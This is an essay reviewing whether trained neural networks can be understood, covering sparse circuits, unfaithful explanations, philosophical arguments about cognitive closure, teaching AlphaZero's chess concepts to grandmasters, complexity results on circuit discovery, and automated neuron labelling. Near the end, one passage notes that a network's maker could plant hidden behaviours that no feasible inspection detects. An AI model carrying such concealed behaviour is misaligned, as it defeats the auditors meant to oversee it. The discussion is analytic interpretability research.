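In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give reasons to expect that a trained network has no description short enough for people. A person can write the program that trains an image-recognition network in under 100 lines, and students learn to understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels that they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.

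They then claim that understanding has so far always required a compact description, and illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to need a very large, unknown number of rules. The importance of these rules is also "heavy tailed", meaning that after someone has learned any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into books, largely without success.

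Lillicrap and Kording connect this with the number of possible games. If a game of Go has 800 moves with 100 possibilities each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and knowledge that excludes half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. This part of the argument is weak, because a game can have any number of positions and still have a short winning strategy. In Nim, where players take turns removing objects from heaps, one rule of binary arithmetic gives perfect play however large the heaps are. A short program would even play Go perfectly by searching every possible game, although no computer could finish running it. People have long failed to write an adequate book on Go, which is better evidence that the game has no short description people can use.

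Lillicrap and Kording think a network with human-like abilities should be harder to compress than Go, because the world is full of details that don't follow from anything else. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made from rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people may know megabytes about each of the roughly 30,000 categories of objects they recognise.

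That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Zheng and Meister's estimate. One megabyte for each of 30,000 categories is 240 billion bits, eight times what a person could take in during a century without sleep. Even 1,000 bits per category would come to 30 million bits, about 20 weeks of work for one expert at 10 bits a second. Object categories are also only a small part of what a language model handles.

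Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working network comes from the world and can't be compressed much. They therefore advise researchers to concentrate on the network's architecture, the measure of success used in training, and the rule for changing the weights, all of which can be described briefly. For neuroscience, they likewise recommend asking how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

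### What the training program leaves out

Knowing how a network learns helps someone build a better one. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the finished weights are of little use beyond the task the network already does, but people can apply the training method to new tasks.

An auditor, by contrast, has to reach a conclusion about one finished network, and the same training program can produce a safe network or a dangerous one, depending on the data. In the pneumonia case, the training program for the neural networks would have been the same whether or not they had learned to send asthma patients home. The data might have revealed the problem, but Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that nobody can communicate a large data set so that another person understands all of it.

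Lillicrap and Kording also set a demanding standard. They ask whether one person can communicate a working model to another, who could then reproduce the network's performance. A description short enough for that would have to contain the facts about balloons. Predicting what would happen if someone removed one part of the network, or explaining one kind of error, may require much less.

### Why a network is not like a gas

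A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, far too many to track, but physicists need only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict how the air will behave when heated or compressed. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, and one could hope for the same with trained networks.

Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are all alike, can change places without making a difference, and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of experience going back to the animal's birth. A trained network is like the brain in this respect. Swapping two of its weights can change what it does, because training set each weight to suit its place in the network.

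A network can have a short description even when its parameters are not interchangeable. Differences between parameters are a good reason not to describe a network by averages over its weights, but there are other ways to shorten a description. The networks that return the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 parameters that are not interchangeable, yet a sentence about attention and copying describes most of what they do. That description is short because one procedure works for many inputs.

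Lillicrap and Kording also accept that an incomplete description can be good enough for a practical purpose. Their example is a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements, which might improve predictions of those movements. What a description can leave out depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know the pressure in a tyre can ignore the positions of individual molecules, but an auditor worried about a rare failure may need exactly the details that a summary omits.

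### Do knowledge and mechanism come apart?

Queloz and Beckmann's formula for the length of a description has one term for reusable structure and another for whatever is left over. Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example shows that the leftover part will be long for any network that stores a lot of knowledge about the world, but it doesn't show how long the reusable part has to be.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised particular texts until they approached their capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less about each text and began to learn patterns that also helped with new texts. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left has to share information between examples. For instance, a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum.

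Morris and colleagues separate what a model has memorised about its particular training texts from its general knowledge of the source those texts came from. General knowledge can include facts as well as mechanisms. Children's fondness for balloons would count, since it helps to predict texts the model has never seen. Their results are evidence that networks find reusable patterns, but not that the patterns are few.

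### Networks trained to have short descriptions

One way to find out is to train a network so that its mechanisms are easier to identify. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model connects to only a few other parts, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept across many parts.

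The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other part of the model stayed frozen at its average activity. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

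The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then produces the matching mark. A person can read this description in under a minute.

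A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the same number of brackets gives a lower average over more text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. When the researchers tried longer nested lists, the complete model made the predicted mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

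The description is short and leaves out nearly everything the model has learned about Python, but it predicted a failure that someone who knew only the task would have had no reason to expect. That prediction is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of the circuit.

These short descriptions took much longer to find than to read. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, 50 people working 250 days could explain 12,500 circuits in a year. Nobody knows whether that would cover most of what a large language model does. If the model's behaviour is heavy-tailed in the way Lillicrap and Kording describe, much of it could remain unexplained after all 12,500.

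### Readable does not always mean shorter

Gao and colleagues found that a larger sparse model could be both more capable and easier to interpret than a smaller one with the same number of nonzero weights. This is surprising if complexity is measured in bits, because a complete description of the larger model is longer. The description has to give each nonzero weight's position as well as its value, and the position takes more bits when a smaller fraction of the weights are nonzero. It takes about 8 bits on average if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11 if one in 1,000 is.

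The extra bits allow simpler connections between the parts. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that people need compact descriptions, but only the description a person uses for a particular question has to be compact. The rest of the network can be any size if the person can safely ignore it.

This is only partly true of the sparse models. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit have 283, and some parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without already knowing which task to look at. An auditor looking for unexpected behaviour doesn't know the task in advance.

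Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to interpret weights without relying on a task. They switched off one weight at a time, and a language model wrote short descriptions of the places in a text where this changed the predictions. In one model, for example, a weight mattered mainly around words like "called" and "shouted". A description passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only in the places that fitted the description recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%.

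In the strictest version of this test, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed. Some of these weights have so little effect that there may be nothing useful to describe, and a better method might explain others. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

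### Short descriptions that fit for the wrong reason

A simple circuit may do a task differently from the complete model. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues but found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

Gao and colleagues ran two checks that partly guard against this. They showed that removing a circuit badly damages the complete model's performance on the task, so its parts do matter, and they tested their prediction about long lists on the complete model. But parts can matter without working together as the small circuit suggests, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test.

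Other tools have a similar weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a toy network whose mechanism the researchers already knew. The network computed its answers in several sequential steps. A cross-layer transcoder, the kind of replacement network that Anthropic uses to trace how a model reaches its answers, produced the same outputs by adding up one-step calculations. This mechanism was simpler than the one in the original network. A short description is therefore poor evidence of success unless researchers also test its predictions about interventions on the original network.

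### The cost of a readable network

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, still described both the size limit and the amount of computation as problems.

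Restricting how many neurons are active may take less compute than restricting how many weights a model has. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the most active neurons in each neuron layer and sets the others to zero. Its circuits were compact enough for people to read, and moderately increasing the number of neurons could make up for the lost performance. It is a research model for testing interpretability methods, so it doesn't show that a company could train a leading system this way.

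Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an ordinary four-layer model by training a sparse model together with translators that convert internal activity between the two. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They call the results preliminary, but the experiments suggest that a readable network could help people study one that is too expensive to replace.

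All of these successes concern simple behaviours. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a post that announced the OpenAI work, asked how the method would scale to something like the high-level goals and principles behind important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that explanations of complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even if all goes well, and that people might need AI systems to make sense of them. They also think such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

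Failing to find a short description of a trained network is weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate the length of the shortest description for every piece of data, so researchers have no general way to tell how close a description is to the shortest one. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that if networks trained on complex tasks are impossible to understand, people might start looking for a way to prove it.

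## Could a network be beyond human understanding in principle?

A network could stay beyond human understanding, however long people studied it, for either of two reasons. People might lack a concept that the explanation requires, as a dog lacks the concept of a mortgage. Or they might be able to follow the explanation if they saw it, but have no feasible way to find it. Philosophers have debated the first possibility for decades, mostly in connection with consciousness, and computer scientists have proved theorems about which explanations a procedure can find.

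If people lack a concept they need to understand a network, an AI system might still have it. But if no feasible procedure can find the explanation, AI systems can't find it either.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve at least in principle, from mysteries, which they can't. In one of his examples, a rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh junctions, because it has no concept of a prime number. Human minds are also products of biology, so Chomsky expects some questions to be mysteries for us. He thinks such limits come with having any abilities at all, since a mind without a definite structure couldn't achieve anything by inquiry.

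Colin McGinn applied the idea to consciousness in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. McGinn thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness but humans are closed to it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not our brains, and observing a brain shows us its parts and their arrangement in space but not anyone's experiences. He argues that neither method can give us the concept that links brain and experience, although a different kind of mind might find the link obvious.

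McGinn's argument doesn't apply to trained networks. It depends on a gap between two sources of knowledge, which researchers don't face when explaining what a network computes. They can record every number and operation, and they already have the concepts to describe each step. If they lack a concept, it must be one for grouping the steps, and a mind that had it would find the network's behaviour simple. Chomsky's argument allows for such a missing concept but gives no reason to expect one for a particular network.

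Humphreys calls something essentially opaque to X if X's nature prevents X from ever knowing all the relevant elements. This condition is easier to satisfy than one that requires X to lack a concept, because the obstacle can instead be a short life. If every weight is relevant, a trillion-weight model is essentially opaque to any one person. It is not necessarily opaque to a community of researchers, which has no fixed lifespan and can recruit new members.

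Friedrich Hayek argued more generally in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies, so a human brain could never fully explain a human brain. If he was right, it could never fully explain a network more complex than itself either. But Hayek accepted that people can explain the principle on which such a system works without explaining every detail. An auditor will usually need more than the principle but less than every detail, and his argument doesn't apply to explanations at that level.

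### Replies from Dennett, Deutsch, and Vlerick and Boudry

Daniel Dennett answered both Chomsky and McGinn in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He points out that animals that can't understand an answer can't understand the question either. A rat, for example, isn't puzzled by prime numbers. But people can ask how a brain produces consciousness, and Dennett knew of no creature that could understand a question but could never understand the answer. He also uses Chomsky's own view that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences. If the best explanation of consciousness fit into one book of short English sentences, and a reader could understand each sentence, it is hard to see why readers could never understand the book.

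The argument about questions has some force for networks, because researchers can ask precise questions, such as why a network fails on a particular input. The argument about books assumes that the explanation is short enough for a reader to connect its parts. A reader may follow every sentence of a million-page explanation and still be unable to connect page 12 with page 800,000. But the obstacle would then be the explanation's length, rather than a concept the reader lacks.

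In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind can understand. A computer with enough memory can run any program that another computer can run, though perhaps more slowly. Deutsch thinks human brains have the same flexibility, so another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

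Deutsch's analogy between minds and computers is a good argument that people can represent any network, since they could in principle work through its program with pencil and paper. But running a program is not the same as understanding it, as ARC's 432-parameter network shows. Deutsch thinks explaining is more creative than following instructions, but then the analogy supports his conclusion less, because the fact that every computer can run the same programs doesn't show that every mind can invent the same explanations.

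In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish being unable to represent a true theory from being unable to find it intuitive. They think McGinn's arguments support only a claim about intuition. For example, physicists can write down quantum mechanics, teach it and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but many still find it baffling.

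Researchers often describe a network's internal activity as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but anyone with the right training can calculate distances in it and predict what will happen if the point moves. A researcher who correctly predicts the effects of interventions has passed a demanding test of understanding, even if the result never feels intuitive. Someone who says that no human could understand a network may only mean that no human could find it intuitive, which is more plausible and much less worrying.

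Even given these replies, some networks might have no explanation that people can grasp. But pointing out that human minds have limits isn't enough to establish this. Somebody would have to identify a concept that people can't represent even with mathematics, writing and computers, and show that no other explanation would do.

### Telling "never" from "not yet"

We know that rats lack the concept of a prime number because we have it. Nobody is in a similar position to see which concepts humans lack. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who shares McGinn's suspicion about consciousness, admitted in *Time* in 2007 that a genius not yet born might refute it with an idea that makes consciousness clear.

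A long failure to understand a network doesn't prove that humans never could. A mathematician from the year 1500 could have spent a lifetime on a textbook of quantum mechanics without understanding it, because the book relies on mathematics that took centuries more to develop. Later generations learned to understand it with the same kind of brain. The Nautilus essay *Science After Super Intelligence* compares advanced AI to an alien visitor who already knows everything that human scientists hope to discover. Learning what the alien knows might happen in stages and take generations, and people who were halfway through could easily conclude, wrongly, that they would never understand the rest.

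Better evidence would come from a serious attempt to teach people a concept that a machine has. If people learned the concept, it would not be beyond them. But suppose talented people made no progress after thousands of examples, years of practice and several different explanations, while other machines learned the concept from a few dozen examples. That would still not prove the concept is beyond human understanding, but it would be much stronger evidence than a team giving up after a year.

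### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The nearest experiment so far used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for chess concepts that people don't know and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

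AlphaZero combines a network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation that the search preferred with others that it rejected. At each step, they recorded the activity in one of the network's layers as a list of numbers, z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for a rejected one. Then they looked for a list of weights, v, such that at every step

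v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. So v measures something that is always at least as strong in the preferred continuation. (If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.) The researchers chose the v whose entries had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero, and called it a concept.

Many of these concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers tried to teach them to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from human games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did. That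 removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

The students were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no verbal explanation and never told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

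| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each gain or loss is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error across 13 concepts with these results can't be below about 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than reported, although all four players did improve.

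In a puzzle on one of the concepts the players had to learn, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, so that Black attacks it with a pawn, and only then retreats to the same square. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, this allows White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn's advance, that sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of the four new ones afterwards.

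The researchers admit that it isn't clear what the examples of this concept have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words. If the test of understanding is prediction, the grandmaster has some understanding of what AlphaZero knows, but would fail a test that required explaining the idea to someone else.

Another concept involved giving up material for space on the board. One player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in a similar puzzle after the teaching. Schut and colleagues write that the concept may be inherently difficult or may just require more examples. They also suggest that unlimited time, instead of the fixed amount the players had, might have led to deeper insights. A failure like this could mean that humans can never learn the concept or that they have not learned it yet.

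The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without teaching. The second set may have been easier by chance. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers mention this explanation but think it less likely, because grandmasters routinely look for such moves anyway.

The researchers had also selected concepts that could be taught to another version of AlphaZero, and their method could only find concepts that appear as weighted sums of a layer's activity. The results therefore don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The concepts are also about chess rather than how the network works. A player who finds AlphaZero's move shares some of its chess knowledge, but couldn't predict the effect of altering one of its layers.

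Within these limits, the study is evidence against the idea that a system trained without human examples must use concepts that people can't learn. Earlier work supports this. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although its training never rewarded it for playing like a person.

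### Physics that physicists cannot follow

Chess puzzles have a correct answer that a computer can check, and a player can use an idea without being able to explain it. Physicists usually want more than a correct answer they can use. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from *The Prediction Revolution*, a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon solve physics problems in ways physicists can no longer understand. He calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

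Krenn hopes that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable chunks, and he doesn't claim that the solutions would stay out of reach forever. Breaking a solution up would help if physicists can understand the parts separately and put them back together. Physicists who had a thousand clear chunks but no account of how they fit together would be in the same position as a team that has labelled every neuron in a network.

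Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks don't explain how the networks work, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on the same excerpt. She later adopted the more modest aim of passing on at least some of a network's knowledge to people instead of trying to describe the whole network. Both reports say that this is hard to extend from chess to science. Science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with a method that works but that they can't explain to their colleagues.

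Krenn's worry is therefore partly about what counts as understanding. A physicist who learned to make correct predictions by studying a network's examples would have matched what the grandmasters did. Krenn would presumably still say that the physicist didn't understand the solution, because Krenn wants a derivation from first principles. Someone could fall short of that standard and still have a good deal of practical knowledge.

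### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, thinks that trained networks may have no general explanation. He starts from cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Suppose every cell in each new row takes the colour its left neighbour had in the row before. After a million steps, the pattern will have moved a million places to the right, and we can know this without working through each step.

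Under a different rule, which Wolfram calls Rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black and the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. If the first row has a single black cell, the pattern soon looks random, and the only known way to find out what happens a million rows down is essentially to calculate the rows in between. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut can replace running it. Proving that a process is irreducible is very hard. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling a question of this kind about the central column of Rule 30.

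Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies the idea to training. Wolfram replaces networks with much simpler systems and improves them by making random changes and keeping those that do no harm. In one experiment, each cell in an array can follow one of two rules, and the aim is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The procedure easily finds solutions, but they differ from run to run, and most show no mechanism that a person can identify. Wolfram also found a solution that anyone can understand, which uses the second rule in a single well-chosen place, but training normally doesn't find it.

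He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. He expects researchers to find limited pockets of reducibility, places where a shortcut exists, but no "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

The experiments illustrate well how training on a task with a simple solution can produce a system without one, but they are weaker evidence about large networks. Wolfram mostly judges whether a mechanism exists by looking at pictures of the system at work. Someone who just looked at the weights of a network trained to find the largest number would also see no mechanism, but Gross and colleagues found one by analysing the weights and testing their account. Gao and colleagues found readable circuits in networks trained to have few connections.

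Wolfram could call each of these successes a pocket of reducibility, in which case no single success would count against his view. The practical question is how much of a network's behaviour the pockets cover. The lack of a general explanation hardly matters if they cover nearly everything an auditor cares about, but it matters a great deal if they cover only the handling of brackets and quotation marks. We can't tell from the simple systems which is closer to the truth for a language model.

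A computer can find a network's output for a given input by running the network, usually quickly. If the computation is irreducible, no other method gets the same exact result much faster, but some features of the computation may still be easy to predict. For instance, anyone can see from the rule behind a chaotic pattern of cells that the pattern spreads by at most one cell in each direction per step, even though nobody can say in advance which cells will be black. An auditor who wants to show that a network never does a certain thing needs a reliable limit of this kind, and may not have to predict every output.

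### Which explanations are hard to find?

Computer scientists have proved more definite results by stating exactly what an explanation must do. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, that gives the same answer as the whole network on one input when every other neuron is switched off. The obvious method, trying every set, is impractical even for a network with 300 neurons, which has 2³⁰⁰ sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion billion sets every second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

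There might be a cleverer method, but one that is fast in every case is very unlikely to exist. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-hard for networks made of layers of ordinary neurons. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

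Finding the smallest circuit is still hard if the network has only a few layers, if the circuit only has to be guaranteed to be close to the smallest size, or if the method is allowed to fail occasionally. Some related questions about circuits belong to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Finding a circuit that matches the network on all possible inputs is also a different problem from finding one that matches it on a few known inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look right in experiments can be misleading.

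The researcher can more quickly find a circuit that isn't necessarily the smallest, but gives the right answer on one input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose the researcher puts the neurons in any order and switches them off one at a time. With none switched off, the network gives its usual answer. Assume that with all of them switched off, it doesn't. Then at some point, switching off one more neuron must break a working circuit. The researcher can find that neuron by testing the circuit at the halfway point, then repeating this with whichever half contains the change. For the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, this would take 19 tests.

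The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful, but the researcher knows at least one neuron that the circuit needs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* looks for circuits with provable guarantees and makes a similar compromise, since some of its algorithms can miss a minimal circuit.

Other results concern inputs instead of neurons. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares networks with several layers to simpler models. One problem it studies is finding the fewest yes-or-no facts about a person that would have to change for a model to give a different decision. This is easy if the model is a single weighted sum, because one can rank the facts by how far each change would move the total towards the other decision, then change them in that order until the decision flips. With several layers, the effect of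 one change can depend on all the others, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

They also ask for the smallest set of facts that settles a decision, whatever the other facts are. Finding it is hard, meaning that probably no fast method always succeeds, even for decision trees, which people often recommend because they are easy to understand. Since anyone can follow a decision tree from the first question to the answer, a hardness result about one kind of explanation is a poor reason to call a model incomprehensible.

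### Hard cases and typical networks

These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that quickly explains every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The proofs usually rely on specially built networks. Neurons can carry out the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so a designer can turn a logic puzzle into a network. A method that could quickly explain every network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. Networks trained on photographs or text aren't designed to encode these puzzles, and they may be much easier to explain.

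Logic puzzles give some reason for optimism. Engineers check computer chip designs with programs that solve puzzles with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-hard and the same programs fail on some puzzles with only a few hundred. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can translate some questions about a network's circuits into problems for which such well-understood methods exist.

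In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues (2024) study whether a chosen set of inputs always determines a model's output, whatever values those inputs take. This question is hard even for a single neuron, because the answer can depend on details such as whether some combination of the neuron's weights adds up to a total just below the threshold, where one more input would tip the result. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is a classic hard problem.

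But the problem is only hard if the numbers have many digits. If a neuron has 1,000 weights and each is a whole number between −127 and 127, there are only 254,001 possible totals. A computer can go through the weights one at a time and keep a list of the totals it can reach, which takes at most about 254 million steps. Many systems store their weights with roughly this precision, so the hard cases wouldn't arise for one of their neurons. A problem that is hard in general can therefore be easy in the cases people meet. This doesn't make networks with several layers easy, because small weights are enough to build logic puzzles.

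Adolfi and colleagues give two reasons for studying the worst case anyway. First, nobody knows enough about trained networks to say which special features would make them easier to explain. Second, existing methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results, or find circuits that don't work as the full network does, which suggests that the theoretical difficulty also shows up in practice. The first reason seems right. The conflicting results are weaker evidence, because poor methods would also produce them on an easy problem.

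Some networks may also be hard to understand because their makers designed them that way. Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, some planted behaviours can escape any feasible inspection. So even if people can understand typical networks, they may not be able to understand one whose maker wanted to hide something.

These theorems apply to AI systems as well as people. If no fast method exists, neither a thousand researchers nor the most capable AI system can find one, though the AI system can get through more cases in a year. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves a similar result about explaining a cognitive system, like a brain, through its circuits. Even if researchers overcame every other obstacle, such as limited access to the brain, the computational difficulty would remain, and approximate answers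 would not avoid it.

The theorems also don't establish that no human could understand a network given unlimited time. Trying every set of 300 neurons would eventually find the smallest circuit, although the search would take longer than the stars will last. The theorems do make it likely that for some networks, nobody will find certain explanations in a useful amount of time, which for practical purposes may be as bad as never finding them.

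An explanation can be hard to find but easy to understand. If someone found a 12-neuron circuit that gave the right answer on one input, anyone could check this by running it, and a person might understand the circuit in minutes. Checking that it gave the right answer on every input could still be hard. The people who train a network can sometimes avoid the search, as Gao and colleagues partly did with their sparse models. The hardness results apply to researchers who must explain an arbitrary finished network without such help.

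## Can people rely on a network they have not understood?

People may still have to decide whether to use a network when nobody can find an explanation of it in a useful amount of time. They could ask an AI system to study the network and report to them, have a computer check a proof about it, or look at how well it has worked so far. Airline passengers rely on jet engines for similar reasons, and hardly any of them could explain one. But somebody at the manufacturer can, and there may be nobody who can do that for the network.

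### How an AI system labels a neuron

In 2023, OpenAI used a method called automated interpretability on GPT-2 XL. A language model, the explainer, reads text that activates a neuron and writes a label for that neuron. A scorer, which may be the same model, then uses the label to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The label's score depends on how well the predictions match the real activity.

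*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common ways to do the scoring:

| Score | What the scorer has to do | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the neuron is at each token | 0 |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the neuron | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it | 0.5 |

A perfect score is 1 in each case. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Suppose a neuron responds only to the question mark in a web address, and the explainer has labelled it "web addresses". In a passage of ten tokens, five belong to an address, and one of those five is the question mark. The scorer predicts an activity of 1 for all five tokens, but the real activity is 1 for the question mark and 0 for everything else. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two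 standard deviations:

0.05 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The same label could get a perfect detection score, because the scorer only has to pick out the passages that contain a web address.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a label about web addresses containing a query scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing test presented either a marked link or some other marked text, so the scorer never had to identify which part of the link mattered. The 95% score for Goodfire's descriptions also comes from the easier kind of test, which involved telling activating passages from random text. People could rely on such a label to learn roughly what a neuron deals with, but not to change how the model processes web addresses.

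### What a high score can hide

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in these scores to how researchers set up the procedure, so a score of 0.8 from one group may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

A scorer may also do well without using the explanation. If researchers always cut their excerpts so that the most active token is in the middle, a scorer can learn to predict high activity in the middle of any excerpt, and a useless explanation will seem to work. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) controls for such shortcuts by training the same scorer with the explanation left blank. An explanation should get credit only for improving on the score with the blank. The paper also scores 105 explanations of 49 features on two sets of text, to see whether the same explanation of a feature scores best on both.

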